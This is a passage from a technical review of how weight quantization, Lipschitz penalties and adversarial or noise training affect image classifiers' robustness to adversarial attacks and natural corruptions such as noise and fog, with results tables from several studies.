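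Lin and colleagues' main comparison also relies on a weak attack, the single-step FGSM. Their ordinary full-precision Wide ResNet scored 39.3 percent under FGSM but only 1 percent under PGD with the same budget of 8/255, so the higher score mostly reflects adversarial perturbations that FGSM fails to find. The experiment shows that quantization can make a network more vulnerable to FGSM, but the full-precision network had little robustness to begin with.

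The remedy limits how much each layer can magnify a change. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. For a chain of layers, the overall factor is at most the product of the layers' constants. If each of 20 layers can magnify a change by 1.2, the whole chain could magnify it by up to 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If every constant is 1, the change cannot grow. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, Lin and colleagues encourage this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

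(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, the layer preserves distances exactly.

The penalty removed the disadvantage of low precision, but most of the improvement didn't depend on quantization. The penalty raised full-precision accuracy under FGSM by 9.8 points, and the best quantized network scored only 2.7 points higher than that. The benefit was smaller against stronger attacks. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, a 1-bit network with the penalty scored 4 percent, compared with 1 percent for the ordinary full-precision network. On images created by running PGD on a separate VGG-16, the 1-bit network scored 50 percent and the full-precision network 64 percent.

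This method may also help with natural noise. When each colour value changed at random by up to 16/255, the 1-bit network with the penalty scored 84 percent, compared with 77 percent for the ordinary one. This makes sense because layers that magnify an attack can also magnify noise and rounding errors, and any of these can change a prediction when the top two class scores are close. Tests on fog, blur and contrast would show whether the benefit extends beyond noise.

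### Conflicting results in earlier studies

Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the evidence and found mixed results. Quantization alone lowered adversarial robustness in Lin and colleagues' study but raised it in work by Wijayanto and others. Several studies reported a benefit from combining quantization with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. Gorsline and colleagues found that weight quantization made no difference once the attack exceeded a critical strength, but they tested only handwritten digits and an artificial task.

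Some of the favourable results may come from gradient masking. One early study of binary networks used random rounding, which can mislead gradient-based attacks. Another study used the tanh function in quantizing activations. Lin and colleagues repeated that experiment on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, attacking each network both directly and with images computed on a separate network.

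| Network | Direct attack | Attack computed on another network |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 48.90% | 59.44% |

A direct attack should normally do more damage because it has access to the network's gradients. For the tanh network it did less, which is a clear sign of masking. With ReLU6, which limits activations to between 0 and 6, both this sign and the apparent advantage disappeared. Gupta and Ajanthan's results for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks are consistent with this. Under the stronger of their two corrected PGD attacks, the full-precision network scored 47.2 percent, while three versions with 1-bit weights scored between 39.3 and 42.1 percent.

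Only one study in Pavlitska and colleagues' review of quantization examined natural corruption. In it, Varghese and colleagues pruned and quantized a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and found that it became more robust to corruptions. This is the opposite of *RobustMQ*'s result for natural corruption, but because they also pruned the network, the improvement can't be attributed to quantization alone.

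### Noise, fog and image frequency

Training a network to resist adversarial attacks often makes it better at handling noise but worse at handling fog. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this by image frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad, gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Natural images contain mostly low frequencies, so random noise, which spreads evenly over all frequencies, adds relatively more to the high ones. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the low ones.

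The researchers compared Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10-C after ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training:

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
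| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Both methods train the network to rely less on high frequencies. This helps when noise disturbs fine detail, but it leaves the network more dependent on the low frequencies that fog and contrast changes affect. The same pattern appears on ImageNet, where noise training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.9 to 69.6 percent under Gaussian noise but lowered it from 57.2 to 47.4 percent in fog.

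Whether adversarial training helps overall again depends on the measure. It raises average corrupted accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raises mCE relative to the ordinary network from 100 to 108, where higher is worse. The ordinary network makes few errors in fog, so the increase from 10 to 27 percent under adversarial training produces a large ratio of error rates. Training with AutoAugment, a varied set of image changes, avoided much of this trade-off, raising average accuracy to 86.1 percent while also improving results on fog and contrast.

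Frequency does not fully explain how a corruption affects a network. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. Adversarial changes spread across the spectrum for an ordinary network and shift towards low frequencies for an adversarially trained one. Removing fine detail, for example with JPEG compression, is an unreliable defence because an attacker can use the frequencies that remain.

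A shift towards low frequencies fits only some of the results for low-bit ResNet-18 networks. It could explain why they do better under attack and lose accuracy on fog and contrast, but not their results on noise and pixelation. Noise training greatly improves accuracy on both, whereas 4-bit quantization gives no meaningful gain on noise and causes one of its largest losses on pixelation. The 3-bit vision transformer described earlier loses more points on noise than on fog or contrast, so such a shift cannot be a general effect of low precision.
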